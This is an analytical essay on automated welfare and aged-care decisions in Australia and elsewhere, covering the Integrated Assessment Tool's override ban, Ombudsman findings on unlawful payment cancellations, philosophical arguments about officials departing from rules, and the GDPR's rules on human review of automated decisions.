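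The Rules spell out the first two stages. In an email of 19 October 2025, however, an official wrote that they do not contain the regression equations used for the third. A simple regression equation has the form

$$s=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\cdots+\beta_kx_k$$

where each $x$ records one fact about the person and each $\beta$ is a weight estimated from earlier cases. The department's equations may be more elaborate, but nobody can work out the result of such an equation from the facts without knowing the weights.

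A delegate cannot confirm from the Rules alone that the software has followed the law. If a programmer entered one of the weights wrongly, the tool could show a different level from the one the Rules prescribe. The department paraphrases section 78 as requiring the prescribed level, so a delegate who replaced the miscalculated one would arguably be upholding the law. But the department's instruction to accept the tool's result makes no exception for such errors, so it may forbid a few overrides that the legislation would allow.

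The department issued the instruction in a new edition of its assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the Act took effect. The manual lets assessors override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care. They can also override it to recommend residential care, unless they are also recommending ongoing home support. They may not move a person from level 3 to level 4, and the department said this applied equally to First Nations people.

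The department told organisations that the change followed "clear legal guidance". It blacked out much of the internal discussion from that October, partly citing legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The Ombudsman agrees with the department on the main point, that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

The software still has an override function, which requires the assessor to give a reason. The department said it would monitor the function and raise unauthorised uses with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. An assessor who uses it to raise someone's level would be recommending a level that, on the department's reading, no delegate has the power to approve.

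### What the assessor still decides

The assessor decides what goes into the tool, including which of its 11 clinically validated tests to use when a person meets the criteria for them. The department says assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests for First Nations people.

An assessor decides how far to trust what people tell her. Suppose a man says he showers by himself every day. One assessor records this without checking. Another asks to see the bathroom and learns that he has been washing at the sink for months because he is afraid to step into the bath. The algorithm would treat identical answers identically, but the two assessors have entered different answers for the same man, so it may assign him different levels.

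Without an override, the same answers always produce the same funding, but assessors still vary in how they turn a person's circumstances into answers. The lack of an override also gives them a new reason to skew those answers. The Wisconsin staff who raised foster children's ratings to increase a payment were also using a tool that turned ratings into money. There is no comparable study of Australian assessors, and the department's monitoring of the override function would not reveal skewed answers.

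If an assessor believes that a woman at level 3 needs level 4 to stay safely at home, the assessor cannot recommend level 4 but can still override the tool to recommend a care home. Few assessors would do this just to get round the ban, and the woman would presumably object. But the ban is awkward in a programme meant to help people stay at home, because it prevents assessors from recommending more ongoing help there than the tool allows.

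After the decision, the delegate can request a correction within 42 days if someone finds an error in the assessment. A wrong answer about the shower would qualify, but the delegate cannot request a correction only because the assessor thinks the level is too low.

### Equal treatment and clinical judgement

The government mainly argues that people with similar needs received very different funding before the change. The department adds that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it more fairly. It is hard to defend a system in which a person's help depends on which assessor visits. The algorithm removes the part of this variation caused by assessors drawing different conclusions from the same facts.

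Consistent results can still be wrong, however, and the department prepared an answer in case it was asked how it could know the results were right without assessors' clinical judgement. The answer was that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors use their judgement when they complete the tool, and that the department would monitor and update the algorithm. A large sample helps most with common situations. If a combination of illnesses occurs in one older person in 2,000, the trial would have included about 11 people with it, too few to show much about what they need.

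Assessors complained of results they considered clinically wrong, and that the algorithm does not take their notes into account. An assessor might write that a woman's husband, who lifts her out of bed each morning, starts chemotherapy next week. If no coded answer captures this, she gets the same level as if he were well. Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reported in April that assessors said the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, and that hundreds of older Australians had reported downgrades.

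Another criticism concerns the tests themselves. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* argues that the error rates of the 11 validated measures compound when assessors use them together, and adds that even an expert who helped design the system is unhappy with it. As an illustration, suppose each measure is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all 11 are right is

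$$0.95^{11}\approx 0.57$$

This figure exaggerates the problem. Assessors rarely need all 11 measures, and with three the chance is about 86 per cent. Some errors would also cancel out or be too small to change the level. The argument is still a good reason to test the algorithm's results as a whole, since reliable parts do not guarantee a reliable combination.

Individual stories are harder to weigh. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes the writer's partner, who has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level 3 of four under the old system, but after a reassessment the algorithm assigned level 3 of eight, which the writer calls "a fraction of the support". The couple cannot pay for the physiotherapy themselves. If the account is right, the loss is serious. But the government also changed the programme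 and its funding levels when it removed the override, so an assessor with full discretion might also have had to offer less than before.

Nobody has published an estimate of how often the tool gets the level wrong, and the Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, together with long waits, co-payments and higher prices, among the things that are "all too often accelerating decline" in older people. It does not separate the harm done by the tool from the harm done by the other factors.

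### Requests for review

An older person who disagrees with her level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to review it. By April 2026 people had made about 800 requests. The department had finalised 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent.

Aged Care Guide gives later figures, from when the Senate was considering a bill to restore the override.

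| Outcome of review | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |
| All | 541 | 100% |

The department changed about a quarter of these decisions, or 59 per cent of the 224 that it either affirmed or changed. The second figure is a better measure of how often reviewers found something wrong once they reached a conclusion, but it leaves out the largest group, the withdrawn requests. Some people may have withdrawn because they got a new assessment, and others because they were tired of the process. The rise from 13 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the 181 requests finalised by April may have included a different mix of withdrawals.

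A reviewer can change a decision without overriding the algorithm. If rule 81-10 binds the delegate, it presumably binds the reviewer too. The reviewer could then find that the assessor recorded the wrong answer about the shower and let the algorithm recalculate the level, but could not decide that the right answers produce too little help. The 132 changes would then mostly be evidence of mistakes in assessments, and would provide little evidence of whether the algorithm works properly when the assessments are correct.

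In March 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, insisted that complaints were minimal. The 800 review requests made in about half a year do amount to under 1 per cent of assessments, if the tool is still processing around 200,000 a year. But to request a review, a person has to know that she can, write within four weeks and have some idea of what went wrong. The people whose needs the tool has most badly underrated may be among the least able to do so.

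### The Senate's bill and the Ombudsman's report

In April 2026, the Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The commissioners for human rights and age discrimination called human oversight, transparency and review essential in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt. Both systems lack human judgement, but their legal positions differ. An official who overrode Robodebt's averaging would have upheld the law, while an assessor who overrides a correctly calculated level would break it.

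Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a private member's bill to restore the override. According to HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, the bill would let assessors vary the algorithm's result if, in their clinical judgement, it was inaccurate. Notices to older people would have to explain how the assessment used the tool. Anyone assessed since November 2025 could also ask for a reassessment. Reassessments could take a long time, since the national audit office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days.

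Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reported on 2 July that the Senate had passed the bill against Labor's opposition. Rae promised that the government would instead devise its own mechanism for contested decisions after consulting over the winter. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee human review. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill cannot become law without Labor's votes. The brain tumour petition accuses the government of blocking it there.

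The response also included an editing function, which critics called a workaround. That criticism is fair if an assessor changes accurate answers to get the level she wants, but not if she corrects wrong ones. The algorithm still determines the level, so the function doesn't help an assessor who has entered everything accurately and disagrees with the result.

In a report on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes reports that he criticised the department for not adequately explaining how answers lead to results. He also found that it had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for a route to review, plain-language explanations, and public access to business rules and algorithms, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

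The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the tool is a "technological black box". The official who had emailed colleagues in October 2025 about the missing equations thought the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both views have some merit, because regression equations are easy to inspect for anyone who has them, but older people did not have them for the first eleven months. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

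He recommended legislation to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

| Proposal | When someone could change a level | Position in late 2026 |
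|---|---|---|
| Ruston's bill | The assessor's clinical judgement indicates that the result is inaccurate | Passed by the Senate only |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | Noted by the department |
| Government's review route | The circumstances are exceptional | Expected in January 2027 |

The difference in wording would matter if the tool systematically underrated people with poor balance and gave thousands of them a level too low. Ruston's bill would let an assessor change each result because it was inaccurate. Under the government's test of exceptional circumstances, a woman with poor balance might fail because her circumstances are so common. Such a review suits people with a rare combination of illnesses that the trial hardly covered, but it is a poor remedy for a fault that affects many people in the same way.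 The department would have to fix that kind of fault in the algorithm itself.

The Ombudsman's test is the broadest. It could cover the woman whose husband is about to start chemotherapy, even if the tool has measured her present needs perfectly. It also leaves the most room for disagreement, because more help is in nearly every older person's best interests if they don't have to pay for it. A delegate would need guidance on how to weigh a person's best interests against a limited budget.

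The *Support at Home Program* inquiry by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs has wider terms of reference, including prices, hardship assistance and the effects on hospitals, First Nations communities and people from other cultures. The government has separately announced an independent review of how the algorithms set levels and priorities, and plans to publish the report in the first half of 2027. If this review compares the tool's levels with careful clinical assessments of the same people, it could provide an error rate, which both sides of the debate have lacked.

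### Payments cancelled without a decision

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework tracks whether people on unemployment payments meet their obligations to attend appointments and look for work. In 2022 parliament changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment. But the two agencies responsible, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) and Services Australia, did not update their software. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the software kept cancelling payments automatically from April 2022 to July 2024.

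The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report in August 2025 subtitled *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework* summarises his main finding, that the cancellations under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 were not lawful. Anderson said that losing income support automatically was likely to have "a profound, if not catastrophic impact" on the people affected.

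Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports 964 cancellations, while Brookes, in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, reports that more than 1,000 job-seekers were affected. Both numbers are small for a national system. Over 28 months, 964 cancellations is about 34 a month, and a few officials could have examined each one. The usual reason for automating, that there are too many cases for people to read, hardly applies to this step.

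Suppose a man stopped answering messages because he was in hospital. After the 2022 amendment, an official should have asked why he had stopped before deciding whether to cancel his payment. The software cancelled it without that step. Caseworkers had no chance to consider a recommendation, so the error was not that one of them wrongly followed it. English lawyers would recognise this as fettered discretion, though the agencies had left an old policy in place more than adopted a rigid one.

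The 964 people lost the chance to have an official consider their circumstances. The official might have cancelled many of their payments anyway, and nobody can now say how many of the 964 would have benefited.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) lists seven recommendations, including that the agencies set up processes to ensure decisions are lawful and to quickly correct errors that automation can repeat on a large scale. Both agencies accepted the recommendations. A second report followed in December, and in DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) the department accepted the recommendations that concerned it.

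### Bans in statute, guidance and software

The two Australian systems failed at different points, and a caseworker who wanted to override the software would have been in a different legal position in each.

| | Home care levels since November 2025 | Payment cancellations, April 2022 to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Forbids a level other than the tool's, on the department's reading | Required an official to consider the person's circumstances |
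| Agency's instructions or processes | Tell assessors to accept the tool's ongoing level | Did not reflect the change in the law |
| Software | Still offers an override function | Cancelled payments with no step for a decision |
| Legal effect of departing from the software | The new level has no legal basis | Sparing someone after considering the case would have been lawful |

A ban in legislation removes the legal power to override. An assessor who raises a level from 3 to 4 does more than disobey her employer, because the delegate cannot validly approve her recommendation. Even if her reasons are good, the law has to be changed first. The department describes section 78 as leaving the criteria and procedures to the Rules, so the government could probably create at least a limited exception by amending the Rules, without a new Act. A later minister could remove that exception just as easily,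 which lends some support to the opposition's demand for an Act.

A ban on overrides in guidance has less legal force than one in legislation, though an assessor may not notice the difference at work. If the legislation already forbids the override, the manual only restates the law. But where the legislation leaves the choice to her, a manual that forbids overrides may itself be unlawful. She can rarely tell which applies unless the agency explains the legal basis, and here the department kept much of its legal discussion private. Either way, she risks trouble with her employer if she overrides the tool, and her employer depends on the department for its contract.

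Software can prevent an override that the law allows if it has no button for one. A caseworker may take the missing button as proof that she has no choice. The Integrated Assessment Tool has a working override button, but the button does not give an assessor any power that the law has taken away. To find out whether an override is lawful, a caseworker has to check the law itself, and most have neither the time nor the training.

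An agency also has to change all three for a new power to have any effect. If the House passed Ruston's bill, assessors would have the legal power to vary levels and a button for doing so, but their manual would still prohibit it. The job-seekers' case was worse, because parliament had required a decision and the software ran for more than two years without providing for one.

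## The arguments over putting fairness above the rule

A caseworker who checks the law may find that the tool has applied it correctly and that no exception applies. In the savings case, suppose the statute counts all savings and has no hardship clause, and the claimant's funeral money puts her 400 over the limit. Granting the claim would break the law, but the caseworker still thinks refusing it is unfair. Should the caseworker ever grant it anyway?

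Software makes little difference to this question. The tool gives the same result as the law, so a caseworker who overrides the tool is departing from the statute. Philosophers were arguing about officials who depart from statutes long before automated tools existed.

### The case for departing

The argument for granting the claim has three premises:

1. Any general rule gives an unfair result in some cases.
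2. The caseworker can recognise such a case.
3. Her role permits her to act on what she recognises.

The classic source for the claim about general rules is Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle argued that every law is universal, but that on some matters no universal statement is always correct. Lawmakers therefore settle for what holds in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. He blamed neither them nor the law, because human affairs are too varied for any general statement to fit every case. His remedy was equity, which corrects the law by adding what the lawmaker would have said if he had been present. He compared it to the lead measuring rule used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

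Aristotle's test, whether the legislators would have made the exception themselves, permits less than it seems to. Legislators who set a limit of 10,000 knew that some people would have 10,400 and that people have to pay for funerals, so they might well have told the caseworker to refuse. The case for an exception is stronger when a claimant is over the limit only because the state has just compensated her for an injury, under a scheme that did not exist when parliament set the limit. The legislators would plausibly have exempted that money.

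Someone who wants to help the woman with the funeral can reply that an unfair result is still unfair even if legislators foresaw it. That is true, but a caseworker who overrides the rule for this reason is overruling the legislators and can no longer claim to be completing their work.

Binns (2022) supports the claim that caseworkers can recognise an unfair result. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, he argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. For example, the caseworker can read the undertaker's estimate, while the tool has only a total.

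But officials may consider less of a case than they think. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees can accurately model judges' bail decisions using a few cues. If caseworkers are similar, one who believes she is judging the whole person may be applying a crude rule of her own that nobody has published or voted for. The finding doesn't show that officials never notice unusual facts, since a model can predict most of a judge's decisions and still miss the rare one in which such a fact mattered. But it does give us less reason to trust a caseworker's feeling that she has noticed something special. Studies of overrides give mixed results on how often caseworkers are right.

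The philosopher Mortimer Kadish and the law professor Sanford Kadish defended a version of the remaining premise in their book *Discretion to Disobey* (1973). Adell (1976) explains in a review of the same title that they thought a legal system itself tolerates some departures from its rules. In their view, every role has ends and prescribed means, and an official normally acts only on reasons that belong to her role, setting aside others that she recognises as a private person. She may act on these "excluded reasons" if they are strong enough, but out of respect for her role she requires them to have much more weight than usual.

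Let $d$ be the weight of the reasons for departing from a rule, $f$ the weight of the reasons for following it, and $s$ the surcharge. An official who simply weighed the reasons would depart whenever $d>f$. With the surcharge, she departs only if

$$d>f+s$$

An official whose role places an infinite surcharge on departing from the rules never departs from them. Kadish and Kadish used the term "recourse roles" for roles that let a person depart from the prescribed means to achieve the role's ends. Their main example was the criminal jury. Jurors who think a conviction would be unjust can acquit against the judge's instructions on the law, and nobody can reverse the acquittal.

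A caseworker is not much like a juror, because she decides hundreds of cases rather than one and an auditor can have her payments reversed. Kadish and Kadish also denied that clerks have a recourse role, because their job is too narrow. Comparing savings with a limit is close to clerical work, but a child protection worker deciding whether to investigate has a role more like that of a judge, which Kadish and Kadish did consider a recourse role. They also accepted that, on their view, if a jury in the American South acquitted a white segregationist of killing a civil rights worker because it sincerely thought this served the public interest, the acquittal would be terribly wrong but would not usurp any authority. Giving caseworkers a similar liberty would protect officials who are conscientious but have appalling judgement.

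Defenders of departing from the rule can answer that caseworkers do more than clerical work, as Lipsky found. Engster and Edge (2022), in *Street Level Bureaucracy, Casework and Justice*, describe them as potentially in a unique position to promote justice. But an official who is well placed to promote justice may still lack permission to do so. Giunta Martino (2025), in *Disagreement and Expressions of Dissent Within Public Institutions*, argues that official discretion covers choices within the law, and that an official who is morally obliged to go further is disobeying. Adell welcomed the idea of a recourse role for judges and lawyers, but he preferred to say that ordinary citizens have a legal duty to obey the law and a moral duty to evaluate it and, in a strong enough case, disobey it.

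A caseworker who faces a clear limit seems closer to Adell's citizen than to his judge. She may sometimes be morally right to depart from the rule, but she can't say that her job allows it. Giunta Martino imagines a welfare officer who must end support for low-income families after a fixed period, even if a family is caring for a disabled child. The reasons for departing from the rule are far stronger there than in the savings case.

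### The case for strict application

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Officials must treat like cases alike.
2. Elected legislatures set the terms on which people receive public money.
3. Claimants need to be able to predict decisions.
4. A rule is worth having only if officials follow it when it seems wrong to them.

Treating people equally requires deciding which cases are alike. Under the savings limit, a woman saving for a funeral and a man saving for a cruise count as alike, and the caseworker objects that they shouldn't. Her opponents can reply that everyone can check a bank balance, whereas officials will disagree about which other differences matter and may act on ones that shouldn't. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence from Kentucky that judges were more likely to override low risk scores when the defendants were Black. In the Colorado child protection trial,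 by contrast, Grimon and Mills estimated that human oversight kept racial gaps smaller than the algorithm alone would have. But the caseworkers there were overriding a prediction, so the result is weaker support for letting them override a limit that a legislature has applied to everyone.

The premise about legislatures concerns who may decide, and can hold even when the official is right. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, imagines the United States Congress concluding that the minimum age for senators should be 35, not the 30 set by the Constitution. Even if 35 were better, Congress would not be entitled to change the age on its own. He also imagines a police officer who wants to bug a dangerous criminal without the required court order. He grants that this might be the best thing to do on that occasion, but would still be reluctant to let the officer revise the rule. Schauer's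 *Playing by the Rules* (1991) develops this account of rules as devices for allocating power. If officials could set aside any rule whenever they thought its purpose required it, the last person to handle a case would have the final say over it.

Legislatures do pass bad laws and leave them in place for years. The Dutch parliament, for example, gave childcare benefit only a narrow hardship clause despite a warning. Alexander (2026), in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, restates the answer from his joint work with Schauer, that even a mistaken law has value because it settles what people are to do when they disagree about what is right. He and Schauer conceded that a settlement could be bad enough to be worse than none. They thought the Supreme Court could be right to demand obedience to its *Dred Scott* judgment, which denied citizenship to Black Americans,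 and Abraham Lincoln could be morally right to refuse to obey. The value of settlement therefore counts heavily against departing from the rule over 400 in savings, but it does not rule out every departure.

Schauer relied little on predictability, which he thought people often overstated. An unexpected benefit doesn't upset the plans of the woman who gets it. But people who believed the published rule can lose money. For example, a widow with 10,300 might read the agency's website and not apply, while her neighbour with 10,400 applies anyway and gets the benefit from a sympathetic caseworker.

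### Six mistakes or ten

Schauer defends the remaining premise, that officials must follow a rule even when it seems wrong, though it can look like rule worship. He starts by distinguishing rules from rules of thumb. An official who drops a rule whenever it gives the wrong result is treating it as a rule of thumb, a summary of what usually works. The rule constrains her only if she sometimes follows it when she would otherwise have decided differently.

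Schauer's reason for wanting such constraint is that officials make mistakes when they depart as well as when they obey. He asks whether it would be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes ten. Suppose a savings limit gives an unfair result in $m$ of $N$ claims. Caseworkers who are free to depart put right a share $c$ of these, but wrongly depart in a share $e$ of the others. The number of mistakes is then

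$$(1-c)\,m+e\,(N-m)$$

If the limit is unfair in 6 of 1,000 claims and caseworkers correct half of those, 3 mistakes remain. If they also wrongly depart from the limit in 7 of the other 994 claims, the total is 10 mistakes, compared with 6 under the limit alone. Caseworkers do worse than the rule even though they decide over 99 per cent of ordinary claims correctly, because there are so few unfair results to correct.

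Schauer notes that the harm mistakes cause matters as well as their number. Suppose an unfair refusal does five times as much harm as an undue payment. The strict rule's 6 unfair refusals then do 30 units of harm. If all 7 wrong departures were undue payments, the flexible system would do 22 units, from those payments and 3 unfair refusals. If all 7 were refusals, the total would be 50. To choose between the two systems, an agency therefore needs to know which way its caseworkers tend to err, as well as how many mistakes they make.

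There is a deeper difficulty for a caseworker who knows that she is looking at one of the 6 unfair refusals. A statistic about 1,000 claims doesn't seem to give her a reason to make a mistake she can see. Schauer largely accepts this. He describes an "asymmetry of authority", in which an agency can be right to forbid a departure that the official would be right to make. Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, argues that no clever drafting can remove the conflict. Suppose the agency tells officials to follow a rule unless the reasons against it win by more than some weight $w$. In any case where

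$$f<d\le f+w$$

the instruction is to obey, although the reasons favour disobeying. Alexander concludes that it may even be right to punish an official who broke a good rule for a good reason.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An agency's designer has to consider all its caseworkers, including those who are confident but mistaken, while a caseworker has to decide one claimant's case. But mistaken caseworkers also feel sure they are right, and a caseworker who decides hundreds of claims a year is in effect choosing a policy for herself. Schauer thought it reasonable for such a person to bind herself to the rule in advance, in case she underestimates her own errors.

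He also suggested severely punishing officials who departed from the rule wrongly, but not those who departed from it rightly, so that only those who were very sure would try. Alexander objected that this could still allow too many unjustified departures and would punish honest mistakes. In welfare, someone would also have to rule on whether the funeral justified the payment, and a fixed limit exists partly to avoid such rulings.

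### One funeral, two caseworkers

If the caseworker grants the claim for the woman with 10,400, the benefit helps someone who is nearly poor enough to qualify, and the cost to each taxpayer is tiny. But the caseworker can lawfully get almost the same result by refusing the claim and telling her that she may apply again once she has paid the undertaker, when she will have 8,900. (This assumes that the law does not penalise people for spending savings on a funeral.) She then loses perhaps a few weeks of benefit, which is not enough to justify breaking a clear law. Giunta Martino's welfare officer may not have this option, since a family whose time has run out can't become eligible by waiting.

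Suppose the caseworker grants the claim anyway, and a colleague refuses another woman with the same savings and the same kind of bill. The colleague has applied the law correctly, so the refused woman has no legal complaint. She still has a moral complaint, because the two claims differed only in who handled them.

A defender of departing from the rule can say that the colleague made the mistake and should have granted the claim too. Otherwise, equality would require the agency to refuse both women, which would leave one worse off and the other no better off. This is a good reply on equality alone. But if every caseworker has to grant such claims, caseworkers have created a funeral exemption that parliament did not pass. If they don't have to, the outcome depends on which caseworker handles the claim, and the differences may not be random. Binns warns that uneven use of human judgement can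 make individual justice unequal, and people who write well or know what to mention are likely to get more of it.

Adell made a similar complaint about *Discretion to Disobey*. Kadish and Kadish thought it could be useful to keep telling jurors that they must follow the law, because jurors who believe this will depart from it only for very strong reasons. They called such a tension between what the law says and what it allows "calculated hypocrisy". Adell objected that well-informed people would learn about the leeway while everyone else still believed the rules were rigid. A benefits office with a quiet custom of ignoring funeral money would have the same fault, and the widow who trusted the website would be among those harmed.

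### Departing against the claimant

A man has 9,900 in savings and wealthy parents who would support him. The tool correctly returns "entitled". His caseworker thinks the benefit is for people with nobody to turn to, and refuses him.

A caseworker who refuses money to someone who qualifies but doesn't need it can argue from the same three premises as the caseworker who helped with the funeral. She can say that the general rule gives the wrong result in this case, that she knows this from facts the tool lacks, and that her role is to serve the purpose of the benefit. Yet most people would find her refusal harder to accept than the funeral payment. Anyone who defends the payment therefore has to explain how the two cases differ or accept both.

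Schauer observes that letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs" sign seems to assert less authority than using the sign to keep out bears and pigs, because an official who narrows a prohibition claims less power than one who extends it. He adds that this depends on how one compares the dangers of too much official power and too little. In welfare, it also depends on how the statute is worded. If the statute says "savings above 10,000 disqualify", making the funeral payment narrows the rule. If it says "people with savings up to 10,000 may receive the benefit", making the same payment extends the rule. But whether it is fair to pay the woman can't depend on which wording the drafters chose.

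Legal entitlement is a better explanation. The refusal takes from the man a benefit he has a right to, while no particular person has a right to have the woman refused. A wrongful refusal may also leave someone without food or rent, whereas the cost of an undue payment is usually spread over millions of people. Aristotle, too, described the equitable person as someone who takes less than his share even when the law is on his side. By that standard, refusing an entitled claimant is the opposite of equity, while waiving a debt is somewhat like it, although the caseworker is being generous with public money rather than her own.

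These reasons justify treating unlawful refusals and unlawful payments differently when an agency pays a cash benefit from an open-ended budget. A caseworker has no good argument for refusing someone who is legally entitled because she thinks the entitlement is unfair, but she might have a moral argument for making an unlawful payment to prevent grave harm if there is no lawful way to prevent it.

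Harsh departures from the rule can also come from a caseworker's superiors. In *The obedience dilemma*, Zgur (2026) argues that frontline officials tend to follow orders from above even when those orders conflict with the law. His main example is the "Erased", people whom Slovenia had removed from its register of permanent residents. Officials would have protected them by insisting on the law. Strict application of the law is often a claimant's best defence against an agency that wants to save money.

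### When another person waits

Generous and harsh departures from the rule differ much less when the budget is fixed. Suppose an agency has 1,000 hours of home care a week and gives 100 people 10 hours each, while others wait. Caseworkers think the tool has given 20 of their clients too little and raise each of them to 15 hours. As care becomes available, the extra 100 hours go to these clients instead of to 10 people on the waiting list.

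Each caseworker knows that her client needs more than 10 hours of care. To justify the increase, she would also need to know that his need for 5 extra hours is greater than that of someone on the waiting list who has no hours yet, and she has not read that person's file. The people who wait longer will probably never learn why. Ranking everyone by the same measure at least takes them into account. This is a strong argument for the Australian government's side in its dispute over home care assessments.

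Still, a ranking can go wrong as badly as a savings limit. A man who relied on his wife to lift him out of bed may need help today more than anyone else on the list if she has just died. Someone who can see the whole list should be able to move him up, but a caseworker acting alone cannot compare his need with everyone else's.

In child protection, a caseworker who decides not to investigate a family is being generous to the parents but may be doing the child great harm. She therefore can't decide whether to investigate just by erring on the side of generosity.

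### Middle positions

A legislature can remove much of the conflict by adding a hardship clause and requiring caseworkers to record their reasons. The caseworker who pays for the funeral is then applying the law, and others can compare her reasons with her colleagues'. But the threshold for using the clause has to be high because, as Alexander points out, a rule that people should follow unless they have better reasons not to would have almost no value as a rule. Even then, officials will depart from the rule more often than they would if it were absolute.

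A legislature that puts fairness above the rule gives up some predictability and equality and accepts more administrative work, and some claimants will still fall just short of the threshold. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank, which pays pensions and benefits, supported a sanctions bill's aim of making penalties more proportionate, but warned that tailoring them more to individuals would make the system more complicated for both citizens and staff.

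Caseworkers can also refer a hard case to colleagues. SVB's *We work according to the intention of the law* describes an "Intention Workshop" that SVB started in September 2016. Staff bring dilemmas from their work and discuss them with colleagues from other departments, particularly when a rule seems to have unintended effects. UWV (2021), the Dutch employee insurance agency, reports that the approach had grown to nine such panels at SVB's offices. SVB also gave staff general principles for weighing a case properly, to encourage them to raise the alarm in time when a citizen was in trouble.

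A panel that sees many cases can more easily notice that two claimants have the same problem than one caseworker can. But referral takes time, which matters to someone who cannot pay the rent. Staff also have to notice a problem before they can refer it, so the panel doesn't help a claimant who never mentions the funeral. A panel also has only the legal power that the statute gives it. If the savings limit allows no exceptions, the panel can't lawfully waive it, even if every member agrees that it is unfair. And if Zgur is right about obedience, a referral to a superior protects claimants only when the superior respects the law.

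Agencies can treat repeated overrides as a reason to change the rule. The Dutch national ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies, criticised politicians in a report on 2021 for offering to tailor decisions to individuals as the answer to bad policy. The ombudsman argued that tailoring hides the fact that the policy was wrong from the start and needs fixing. This is a serious objection to caseworkers quietly making exceptions, because each one who pays for a funeral against the rules removes a complaint that might have persuaded parliament to exempt funeral money for everyone.

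Reporting a problem can work. In 2024, SVB welcomed a bill that would change several things it had raised, including a complicated test of people's assets. But a new law comes too late for the claimant whose case revealed the problem, and caseworkers who only report unfair refusals have to let them stand until the law changes.

Repeated overrides are also only a reason to review a rule, because they may reflect sympathy for a particular kind of claimant, or a local habit, rather than a defect. Even when the caseworkers are right, the agency must be careful about what it changes. In the savings case, the tool is applying the limit correctly. If its developers changed it to ignore funeral money because caseworkers kept doing so, they would make individual breaches of the law automatic. The agency can lawfully add a box to the form asking what savings are for, count how many people it refuses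 because of money saved for a funeral, and send the figures to parliament, which alone can change the limit.

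## What the law requires of human review

Agencies often defend automated tools by saying that a person makes the final decision. In the European Union, the law treats the refusal of a benefit as an automated decision if the caseworker only signed the tool's output, and an agency may make automated decisions only under certain conditions. The refusal is an ordinary administrative decision if the caseworker really decided the case.

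### Article 22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article covers both rule-based and predictive tools. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, and guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give the denial of child or housing benefit as an example. The hard question in welfare cases is therefore usually what "solely" means.

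An agency may still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies mostly need a law that authorises it. German social security law, for instance, allows fully automated decisions when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated procedure would miss. Under a law like this, an agency could lawfully refuse the woman with 10,400 in savings without a caseworker reading the decision.

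Article 22 of the GDPR expressly guarantees human intervention only for automated decisions based on a contract or consent. If a statute authorises the automation, that statute must provide the safeguards. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention among these safeguards, but a preamble is not binding in the way an article is. EU data protection law therefore does not give every benefit claimant a right to a human decision. However, an agency without such authorisation cannot automate refusals and present them as human decisions.

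### Authority, competence and the relevant facts

Under the authorities' 2018 guidelines, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they come from the bodies that enforce the regulation.

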